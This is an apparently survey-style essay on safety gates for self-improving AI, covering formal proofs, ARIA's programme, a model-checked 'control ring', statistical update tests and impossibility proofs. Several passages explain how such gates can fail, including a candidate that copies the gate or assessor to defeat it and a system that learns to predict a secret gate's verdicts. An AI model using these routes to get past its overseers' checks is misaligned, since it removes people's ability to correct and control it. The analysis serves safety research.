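| Part | Question | Weak version | Strong version |
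|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen if the system did this? | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Which outcomes are acceptable? | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Comprehensive safety rules that people have written in a formal language |
| Verifier | Does the system meet the specification in the world model? | Improvised tests | A limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed |

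Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels and consider only the top three strong enough. Even the weakest of the three must show how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked, which ordinary testing can't do. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day.

This arrangement suits a self-improving system because the verifier can check the system's outputs without analyzing its internals. If every output must pass the check, a developer can replace the weights and keep the same world model and specification. However, this works only if the system has no other way to affect the world. A new version may be able to exploit a route that the old one couldn't, and attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

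### Code and machines that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would build the checks into the equipment around the AI as well. Their basic unit is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. Chips would run only such code. Drones, DNA synthesizers and factories would contain "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks that a rule is met before the device acts. "Meta-contracts" would control changes to those rules, for example by requiring a vote.

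Under this scheme, a self-improving system couldn't run its successor without supplying a proof the chips accept. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof-checker, and people keep control of the specification. One checker for the Metamath proof language is only about 300 lines of Python, so people can inspect it.

The scheme also puts several barriers in the way of a single attack. Suppose terrorists want to use an AI to design a virus, a laboratory synthesizer to make it and drones to spread it. The design program would need a proof that its product is safe for people, the chips running it would need a certificate for the program, and the synthesizer and drones would each need their own proofs.

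Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof of safety is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument is reasonable for a computer whose every state the axioms describe. It is much weaker for the outside world, where the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow some world in which the property fails, which may not be the real one.

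### What would stand in for human survival

Nobody has a formal specification of human survival that a verifier could use. Tegmark and Omohundro mention "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and turn to easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

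Human behaviour makes it hard to use survival directly as the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. But if a leader's list includes starting a nuclear war after reading any message, no system that sends messages can pass. If the modellers leave that behaviour out, the proof doesn't cover it.

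A substitute property can be too weak or too strict. For example, a ban on listed pathogens doesn't cover one that nobody has thought of. Requiring a system to have no incentive to influence the outside world may be enough for safety, but it would exclude most useful systems, including those that would make human survival more likely.

Substitutes may also get worse as the system improves. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The same specification may therefore be good enough for the fifth version but fail for the tenth.

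The closest substitute for the no-decrease promise comes from the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One example of a specification in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This bound compares an update with inaction, not with the current version, so an update that is better than doing nothing but worse than the current version could meet the specification and still break the promise.

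### When the truth lies outside the model

Suppose a verifier proves that, in every world model in a set, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. It also gives a probability of 2% that the truth lies outside the set. The proof says nothing about those worlds, so the only safe assumption is that catastrophe is certain in them. The overall bound is

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.020001

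or about 2%. A far better proof hardly helps. With a cap of one in a billion, the bound falls by only about one part in twenty thousand, whereas reducing the doubt from 2% to 1% halves it.

A weaker proof can therefore be worth accepting if it covers more worlds. Suppose the modellers widen the set until the chance that it omits the true world is 0.5%, but the lowest cap they can now prove is one in a thousand. The overall bound is 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005, or about 0.6%. That is less than a third of the earlier figure, even though the proven cap is a thousand times higher.

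The 2% is too pessimistic if worlds outside the set are mostly harmless. If the chance of catastrophe in those worlds is 5%, the total risk is about 0.1%. But that 5% is a judgement about worlds nobody has modelled, and no proof supports it.

These figures limit the total danger, while the no-decrease promise concerns the danger that an update adds. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the old version and 15% with the new one. The update then adds 0.02 × 0.05, or a tenth of a percentage point, to the chance of catastrophe. If nothing offsets that increase, the update breaks the promise, even though both versions pass the same proof with the same one-in-a-million cap.

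The guarantee also weakens over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand per day, the guaranteed probability is about 99.7% for a month and about 69% for ten years.

They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes again. A monitor would also watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup. Renewal alone doesn't solve the problem, since about 120 monthly guarantees of 99.7% multiply to the same 69%. Renewal helps if the developers find and correct errors in the model between approvals, before an error causes a catastrophe.

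### A property checked at every release

Developers can already check much narrower properties from one version to the next. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, followed Antahkarana, an open software system for running AI agents, through a first series of six gates and then six further releases. Each new capability had to pass a suite of automatic tests created before the capability itself, as well as all the earlier suites.

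The central property is that no action can bypass the system's "control ring". A separate component scores each proposed action for novelty and risk, and the ring allows or blocks the action based on the score. For each action it allows, the ring issues a signed token that works once, for that action only. The component that carries out actions rejects any action without a matching, unexpired token.

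Soni modelled a simplified version of this mechanism as a finite-state machine. A checking program visited all 291 reachable states and found no way to bypass the ring. It also confirmed that no token works twice and that an agent takes no action after a supervisor has paused or stopped it.

A checker with a bug might approve everything, so Soni also gave it models with deliberate faults. The checker found the bypass in four steps, the reused token in five and the agent that escaped its supervisor in eight. To check the model against the real code, Soni replayed records of the software's actions through the model. It accepted a million synthetic records of permitted behaviour and rejected a record that contained a bypass.

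The rules for self-modification look a little like the no-decrease promise. The system may make its own policy stricter without approval, but a person must approve any change that makes it looser. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. It can propose changes only to policy rules, because the proposal format cannot refer to the machinery that judges proposals.

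A later release also let the system improve its abilities. The gate accepted only updates that increased externally verified correctness. A small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

Soni reports that the six original safety rules held without change through all six later releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three capabilities and needed no new rule. This is useful evidence that a developer can keep a safety mechanism in place while building on it.

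The evidence is also limited, as Soni acknowledges. The check is exhaustive only for a small model, and it doesn't cover the learned component that produces the novelty scores. Every result comes from the project's own tests. Soni reran the checks at each release but didn't prove that future growth can't break the rules.

Rechecking an unchanged 291-state model will give the same answer however much the surrounding software changes. Evidence about each new release must therefore come from comparing the model with the running code, and live monitoring observes only some of the code's behavior.

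The property also falls far short of guaranteeing human survival. If the scoring component gives a lethal action a low risk score, the ring may issue a token and let the action go ahead. The property would still hold, because nothing bypassed the ring.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical and social. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail, but they had no such guarantee for the landing itself. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about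 50% to 40%.

Biology looks much harder to model. According to the essay, researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A modeller would also need to know the body's starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that stopping a synthesizer from making particular dangerous sequences doesn't require simulating whole bodies. This is a fair answer for Dalrymple and colleagues' narrower examples, though blocking particular sequences doesn't protect against a dangerous one that nobody has listed. But Tegmark and Omohundro ask for biological designs that are "provably safe for humans", and according to the essay, a model that could support such a proof is far beyond anything researchers have attempted.

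Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, counters that someone must still show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

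They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing because a proof must cover every action the system might take, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The model might also come too late if only a dangerously capable AI could build it.

Large neural networks are a separate difficulty because, according to the same talk, even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for current verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks. They would use networks to discover methods and then convert those methods into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool converted a network that adds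 numbers into Python, and researchers then proved the program correct for all numbers.

But most of what people want from large models, unlike addition, has no exact definition. In the talk, the critic also predicts that explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers who insisted on proofs would then have to give up some performance or leave part of the system unverified.

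### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA began its programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper was less likely, and had turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

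The programme had also dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA (2025) explained that many of the abilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to be developed soon without it. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs.

The programme's first application is cybersecurity, where the method has a track record. Ammann cites work at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and its thesis lists no plan to verify that successive versions of a frontier AI system do not lower the chance of human survival.

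## Capping the total risk with statistical checks

A developer who can't prove that an update is harmless can still test it. Test results are sometimes wrong, so the developer can't promise that the gate will never accept a harmful update, but can promise to keep the total chance of accepting one within a risk budget, however many updates follow.

Whether anyone can keep such a promise depends on how errors add up. Suppose the gate has an independent 0.1% chance of accepting something harmful at each update. The chance of getting through 1,000 updates without an error is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 updates, it is about 0.005%.

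Now suppose that the chance of error is 1% at the first update, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + … ≈ 0.0111

or about 1.1%, even if the updates never end. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. A slower fall can also be enough. If the chance of error is 1% divided by n² at the nth update, the total is about 1.6%. But if it is 1% divided by n, the sum grows without limit.

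Each of these percentages is the fraction of proposals that are harmful multiplied by the gate's false acceptance rate, which is the fraction of harmful proposals it accepts. If one proposal in ten is harmful and the false acceptance rate is 1%, the chance of accepting a harmful update is 0.1% per proposal.

### The argument over a billion self-modifications

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle started a long argument about whether error rates could fall in this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that introduced the paper, explains that the aim is for no self-modification to add a significant independent chance of catastrophe, rather than for absolute safety. It therefore calls statistical testing "not suitable" for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to code that affects how the system represents its goals.

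Defenders of this position spoke of a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification had the same independent chance of error, that chance would have to be about one in a hundred billion to keep the total risk under 1%.

A critic replied with the shrinking series above. The critic was right that the error rate at each step need not start close to zero, but another participant asked why it would fall at all. If the errors are independent, surviving the first thousand modifications doesn't make the next one safer. Outside help from people or weaker AI systems might lower the rate, but the participant doubted there would be enough help or time. The critic pointed to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before its growth became fairly dependable, and expected AI to become more stable similarly. The comparison shows that some changing systems become steadier, but it gives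 no reason to expect the error rate to fall fast enough.

Someone else suggested looking for a process like a martingale, in which a chance of moving away from failure balances each chance of moving towards it. Let X measure the system's condition on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose no step lowers the expected value of X. If X starts at 0.9, its expected value is still at least 0.9 after a billion steps. Since X can't exceed 1, the chance that it is above 0 is also at least 0.9. The system can therefore take some risk at every step and still have at least a 90% chance of never failing.

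The no-decrease promise already has this form, with the survival probability as X. One participant raised a similar objection, that the martingale describes the goal without showing how to reach it. The person who proposed the martingale thought it could still suggest a rule, such as taking a risk only when the system expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by as much. Another participant asked where the guarantee for each step would come from. Test results support such a guarantee only while later cases resemble the tested ones, and a self-improving system keeps encountering new situations.

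The two sides also disagreed about how far careful reasoning could go without proof. One defender of proof imagined a person, copied into a computer, who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own mind. The defender expected the person either to end up with different values or to stop long before the billionth change because they couldn't be confident enough in each one. A critic replied that a self-improving program can choose changes that are easy to check. That is a good answer for changes to short, well-understood code, but developers have much less choice when an update consists of new weights.

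### How reinforcement learning limits bad updates

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A new policy that looks better can turn out worse because it may lead the agent into situations the old policy rarely reached.

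Sham Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration, from 2002, handles this with small steps. The agent follows the new policy for a fraction α of its choices and the old policy for the rest. The guaranteed change in performance has the form

gain ≥ a × α − c × α²

where a is the new policy's average advantage in the situations the old policy reaches, and c allows for the damage that a shift to other situations could do. With a = 0.1 and c = 2, the best choice of α is 2.5%, which guarantees a gain of 0.00125. Above 5% the guarantee disappears.

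Trust region policy optimization (John Schulman and colleagues, 2015) limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones. The limit required by the theory makes the steps very small, so the practical algorithm uses a looser one and loses the strict guarantee. Both methods assume that the environment follows the same rules before and after the update. They also need an accurate value for the new policy's advantage, which the agent can only estimate.

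High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows for errors in that estimate. The developer records what happened under the old policy, then reweights the records to estimate what would have happened under the new one. If the old policy takes an action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 30% of the time, each use of that action triples the record's weight. The developer uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it, and adopts the candidate only if a cautious lower limit on its expected reward is above a required level, such as the old policy's performance.

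This method still assumes an unchanging environment and requires the developer to know how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action. The strict version also requires limits on how large the reweighted rewards can be. Above all, the records contain no evidence about actions that the old policy never took. They are therefore of little use for judging a new ability, and updates that add new abilities are the kind that might threaten human survival.

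### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply similar statistics to updates of any learning system. They keep the Gödel machine's rule that the system must justify each change before making it, but accept a statistical test instead of a proof. They first proposed the method in an October 2025 preprint.

The developer first fixes a score between 0 and 1 and the set of cases on which to measure it. The system can use any method to search for promising updates, using development data. Once the system has chosen a candidate, the developer freezes both the candidate and the current version, and sets the allowed chance of error for this test. The developer compares the two versions on fresh confirmation data only after taking these steps. This order matters because a candidate chosen for its good results on some data tends to look better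 on that data than it really is.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each comparison, bets a fixed fraction of the money that the candidate will score higher. If the candidate is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. A test with an error limit of 5% therefore accepts the candidate if the gambler reaches $20. The developer may check the gambler's total at any time without weakening the guarantee.

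Each test uses up part of the risk budget, whether or not the candidate passes. If the whole budget is δ, one possible limit for the nth test is

6δ / (π²n²)

These limits add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. If δ is 5%, the first test may have an error rate of up to about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The error rate falls because the developer demands stronger evidence each time, which answers the question from the forum debate. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error limit, so the developer can meet this demand when good test cases are plentiful.

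If each test respects its limit, the probability of ever adopting an update that fails to raise the test score is at most δ. The probability that the score never falls from one version to the next is therefore at least 1 − δ, or 95% with a 5% budget.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that estimates integrals, where they could calculate the true effect of every update. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposed updates each. When the program adopted any update that looked good on eight quick comparisons, it adopted at least one bad update in 76.5% of the series. With the full method it adopted none, and its final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error rate at every test also let through no bad updates, and it used fewer comparisons than the full method.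 At a stricter accuracy setting, none of the three approaches made any errors, and all ended with the same success rate.

In a simulation with noisier evidence, between 0.15% and 0.20% of series included a bad adoption under the budget, compared with between 3.35% and 3.95% under the constant 5% rule. But nearly all of the difference came from updates with no effect, since neither method accepted more than a handful of harmful ones. The budget also blocked useful changes. When improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 good updates per series, while the constant rule accepted 1.30.

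The most realistic test used an image classifier. The first candidate was a copy trained further at a lower learning rate, so each training step changed its weights less. On 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool of images, the candidate was right and the current version wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on the development data, but on fresh draws it was right and the current version wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, and the gate rejected it. On images not used in the decisions, the accepted update had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%.

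Those two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that its error rate holds over a long series. They also decline to count earlier reported acceptances on another image task and a simulated moon lander, because the error bounds they had displayed don't support those acceptances.

### Where the statistical guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only the chosen score. Wu and colleagues note that it does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, a disastrous answer counts no more than an ordinary wrong one. An update could therefore raise the average score while adding a small chance of extinction, and the gate's rules would allow it.

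The test cases must also still represent the situations that matter. When those situations change, the developer needs a new argument that the test is valid, and dividing the budget into new periods doesn't provide one. According to Wu and colleagues, a later framework called SEA reuses their spending rule but doesn't prove that a system is safe when its own updates change the conditions of testing. The guarantee also assumes that the system can't alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the remaining budget.

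Capping the total risk also limits how long the improvements can continue. Suppose no single test can produce evidence more than C times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement. Then a test with error limit α accepts a real improvement with probability at most C × α. Summed over all tests, the expected number of acceptances is at most C × δ, so with probability 1 the acceptances eventually stop.

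The result is little help in predicting when they will stop, because C can be as high as 2^512 for tests that use at most 512 simple win-or-lose comparisons. But it does show that improvement can't continue forever with a fixed lifetime budget and a fixed amount of evidence per test. A developer may avoid this limit by gathering more evidence for later updates.

### Scrivens's two conditions

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that gates for self-improving systems should verify updates instead of classifying them. A classifier here is a gate that uses some features of an update to predict whether it is safe. Scrivens's nearest practical example is red-team evaluation, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

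Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at the nth proposal, and let tₙ be the probability that it accepts the proposal if the proposal is safe. Scrivens requires two things of a gate:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … must be finite, which limits the total risk.
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

The second condition rules out a gate that rejects everything.

The main theorem concerns safe and unsafe updates that overlap, so that no set of features occurs only among safe ones. Take the set of features that the gate accepts. If that set contains very few of the unsafe updates, the overlap means that it can't contain many of the safe ones either. Scrivens turns this into the inequality

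tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. Suppose that the features reduce to a single number, and that safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The inequality then holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If the false acceptance rate at the nth proposal is 1/n², then tₙ is at most 2.72 divided by n^(4/3). These values add up to less than 10 over an endless series, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average.

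The theorem applies when the false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that it doesn't cover slower schedules such as 1/(n × (ln n)²), which also have a finite sum. On such a schedule the best possible classifier may meet both conditions, so the claim that no classifier can is too broad. Acceptances on these schedules would still be rare.

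### Where the figure of 87 comes from

For a limited number of proposals, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier could achieve. Let N be the number of proposals, B the sum of the false acceptance rates, and s the separation between the centres of the two bell curves in standard deviations. The ceiling is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The formula spreads the budget evenly over the proposals, which is the best a classifier can do.

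Take a million proposals, a budget of 1.0 and a separation of 1.0:

1. The false acceptance rate at each proposal is 1.0 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.000001.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is about −4.753.
3. Adding the separation gives −3.753.
4. Φ(−3.753) is about 0.0000872.
5. Multiplying by a million gives 87.2.

Scrivens's arithmetic is right, but calling this number a classifier's "utility" needs qualification. It is the expected number of accepted updates if all million proposals are safe. If only half are, the expected number is about 44. The formula also counts safe updates whether or not they are improvements.

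A budget of 1.0 is generous as well. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. If only 1% of the proposals are unsafe, the chance falls to about 1%. The budget alone therefore doesn't determine the danger, because it leaves out how often unsafe proposals come up.

Scrivens writes that a finite sum of false acceptance rates makes the system "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means safe with probability 1. This claim is wrong, but the weaker claim in the paper's introduction, that the probability of never accepting an unsafe update is positive, is correct. Suppose the false acceptance rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and every proposal is unsafe. The rates add up to 1, but the chance of avoiding every error is only about 29% if the errors are independent. A finite sum does ensure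 that the number of errors is finite with probability 1, but a single error may be enough to cause human extinction.

The ceiling depends heavily on the budget and the separation. The same formula gives these figures for a million proposals, all of them safe:

| Separation | Accepted with a budget of 1.0 | Accepted with a budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,950 | 152 |
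| 4 | 226,000 | 53,500 |

A budget of 0.01 keeps the chance of accepting any unsafe update at or below 1%, even if every proposal is unsafe. But at a separation of 1.0, the gate then accepts only about two safe updates in a million. The ceiling has little effect on a gate with much better evidence. If each test case gives independent evidence of the same quality, sixteen times as many cases raise the separation from 1 to 4, and the value in the first column rises from 87 to 226,000.

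This agrees with the limit that Wu and colleagues found, since in both results improvement eventually stops when the evidence for each decision stays the same. Statistical checks need not fail if a developer can keep gathering better evidence. Developers can often do this for ordinary errors, but nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction.

### The experiments with classifiers

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion preprint, Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. About 19% of random changes to a safe version of the network left it safe. All 18 failed the two conditions, including neural-network classifiers that had classified every training example correctly. One gate, retrained every 50 steps, lowered its false acceptance rate to about 2% on average,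 but it rejected everything after step 42.

This supports the theorem less than it may seem to. A classifier with any constant false acceptance rate above zero fails automatically, because adding up the same rate over endless updates gives a total with no limit. Most of the classifiers had no way to demand stronger evidence as the series went on. Their failures do show that high accuracy in training is a poor guide to a gate's errors on new updates. The separation Scrivens measured in simulated robot tasks was also below 0.1, close to the top row of the table.

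### Accepting only changes inside a safe ball

Scrivens's alternative is to find a version that is safe with some room to spare, and to accept only updates close enough to it that they can't use up that room. In the robot example, the room to spare is the margin m, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle over a fixed list of journeys. Suppose also that changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than

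r = m / L

then moves the path by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The acceptable versions form a ball of radius r around the original one, and the gate only has to measure how far the new weights are from the centre. Within the listed journeys, its false acceptance rate is zero.

The ball is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the update, and the theorem about overlap covers every such rule. The ball avoids the theorem's conclusion only because it contains no unsafe updates, so the assumption of overlap is false for a gate with access to the weights themselves. Scrivens presents this as a difference between classification and verification, but it depends on reliable knowledge of a region where nothing is unsafe, which any classifier could also use.

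The comparison with the figure of 87 is also uneven. Scrivens gives the ball about 500,000 accepted updates in a million, roughly 5,700 times as many as 87. But unless the ball moves, all 500,000 versions lie within the same small distance of the original. In the companion experiments, 200 steps of directed improvement inside one ball raised the robot's performance by about 3% and used up 95% of the radius.

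For robot controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens derived a value of L mathematically. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, Scrivens used a weaker method, estimating L from random trial changes and multiplying the result by five for caution. In this test, Scrivens changed only 147,456 added weights and counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball passed, and the gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates.

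The test was easy to pass. The limit was 32.6, twice the starting perplexity of 16.3, but no sampled version inside the ball raised perplexity by more than about 0.05. Even outside the ball, 92 of 100 versions passed. Scrivens had also capped the radius at half the size of the original weights, because m divided by L would have given a far larger ball. Perplexity also has little to do with danger, since a model can become more willing to help someone build a weapon without getting worse at predicting text.

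When Scrivens used a derived formula for L on language models, the ball was large enough for only about three or four training steps on a model of GPT-2's size and about two on a model with 7 billion weights. To go further, the developer must move the ball to a new centre and check safety there again. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, using an estimated L. The model moved a distance of 234 times the radius of a single ball, with no detected safety violation in 200 steps. But a stricter check, with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, found 20 violations that the simpler check had missed. The ball's safety guarantee depends on the check at its centre being right, and nobody has a check for human survival that could certify even the first centre.

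## Why no automatic check can be both safe and complete

Proofs, verified models and statistical tests all reject some good updates or risk accepting bad ones. Moser and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this problem entirely. They prove that if a gate is a program that always reaches a verdict, and an update can be any program, the gate must either accept some update that isn't an improvement or reject one that is, so it can't be both sound and complete.

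### A candidate that defeats the gate

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current version, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. Suppose a gate is both sound and complete. Since the gate is a program, another program can contain a copy of it. The proof builds a candidate, q, that does the following:

1. Run the gate on the question of whether q should replace p.
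2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, which is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

This construction requires q to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs, guarantees that such a program exists. Step 1 must also finish, so the proof covers only gates that always halt. The candidate q computes the gate's verdict itself, so it would output 1 even if the developer ignored the rejection and installed it.

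Under the no-decrease promise, an update may also leave the score unchanged, so the proof needs a small change. If p has the lowest possible score, no update can lower it, and a gate could safely accept everything. Suppose instead that p outputs 1 and q is defined as before. If the gate accepts q, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the gate is not safe. If the gate rejects q, it has rejected an update that would have kept the score at 1, so it is not complete.

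### Does human survival fit the proof?

Moser and colleagues show that the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, as long as one possible program scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

The chance of survival meets the condition that some programs are better than others as long as the system can affect the world. For example, a system that controls a DNA synthesizer could order harmless sequences or lethal ones. If nothing the system did could change the chance of survival, no update could lower it, and the gate could accept every update.

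Survival may not depend only on what a program computes, because speed matters too. Two programs can give the same answers while one runs a thousand times faster, and the faster one may be much more dangerous. The candidate in the proof is also slower than the program it imitates, because it has to run the gate first. Uncertainty about the outside world isn't a problem, because the score can be an average over everything that might happen.

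The argument can still hold despite this difference. Suppose the survival probability is 0.80 with the current version, 0.82 with a second program, and 0.78 with a third. The candidate imitates the 0.82 program if the gate rejects the candidate and the 0.78 program if the gate accepts it. The gate still fails unless the delay itself changes the survival probability by about two percentage points.

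The promise relies on a named assessor's estimate of the chance of human survival. If the assessor is a program that always returns a number, the gate can keep the promise every time by comparing the estimates with and without a candidate update. But those estimates can be wrong, because a candidate can contain a copy of the assessor and behave badly whenever the assessor rates it highly. Installing that candidate would keep the promise by the assessor's estimate while making human extinction more likely.

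### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no program can reliably find an improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Such a program might have been enough for a developer who didn't need a verdict on every update. In the proof, the list starts with a candidate that is bad if the program picks it and good if the program doesn't, and the rest of the list is copies of the current version. Adapting the proof to the no-decrease promise requires replacing those copies with worse programs, since a copy of the current version would be an acceptable answer.

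Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate the gate's chance of accepting, and accept whenever that chance is at least one half. This program would be both sound and complete, which is impossible.

This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine, because its error limit applies to an average score on chosen test cases, not to everything a program might do. The limit Scrivens found is also separate, because it arises when safe and unsafe updates look alike.

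Keeping the gate secret is more useful in practice. A system that can't see the gate's code can't copy it into a candidate. A candidate that would defeat the gate still exists, but the system may never find it. But every acceptance or rejection gives the system some evidence about how the gate works, and a reviewer's written comments give it more. A system that proposes thousands of updates may learn to predict the verdicts quite well.

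Moser and colleagues also consider gates that store earlier decisions and groups of AI systems that review each other. Memory can change which candidate defeats a gate, but for every state the gate can reach, there is some candidate that defeats it. A group of programs has the same limitation, because a single program can simulate the whole group.

### What a gate misses if it demands proof

A check like the Gödel machine's, which accepts an update only if there is a proof that it is an improvement, is sound if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that such a check must miss infinitely many real improvements.

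A program could list every update the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs and checking them one by one. But no program can list every real improvement. To confirm that q improves on p, it must confirm that p scores 0, and p might run forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Since the gate accepts only real improvements but can't accept all of them, it must miss some. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the first program's list by hand, and that program would then list every real improvement, which no program can do. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many.

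The same difficulty applies when a system must never do something terrible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. The gatekeeper can eventually detect any program that takes a forbidden action by running it for long enough. But no system of checkable certificates can cover all the programs that never take the action while excluding all those that do.

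One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. A test of a million steps finds nothing wrong, but that doesn't prove the program is safe.

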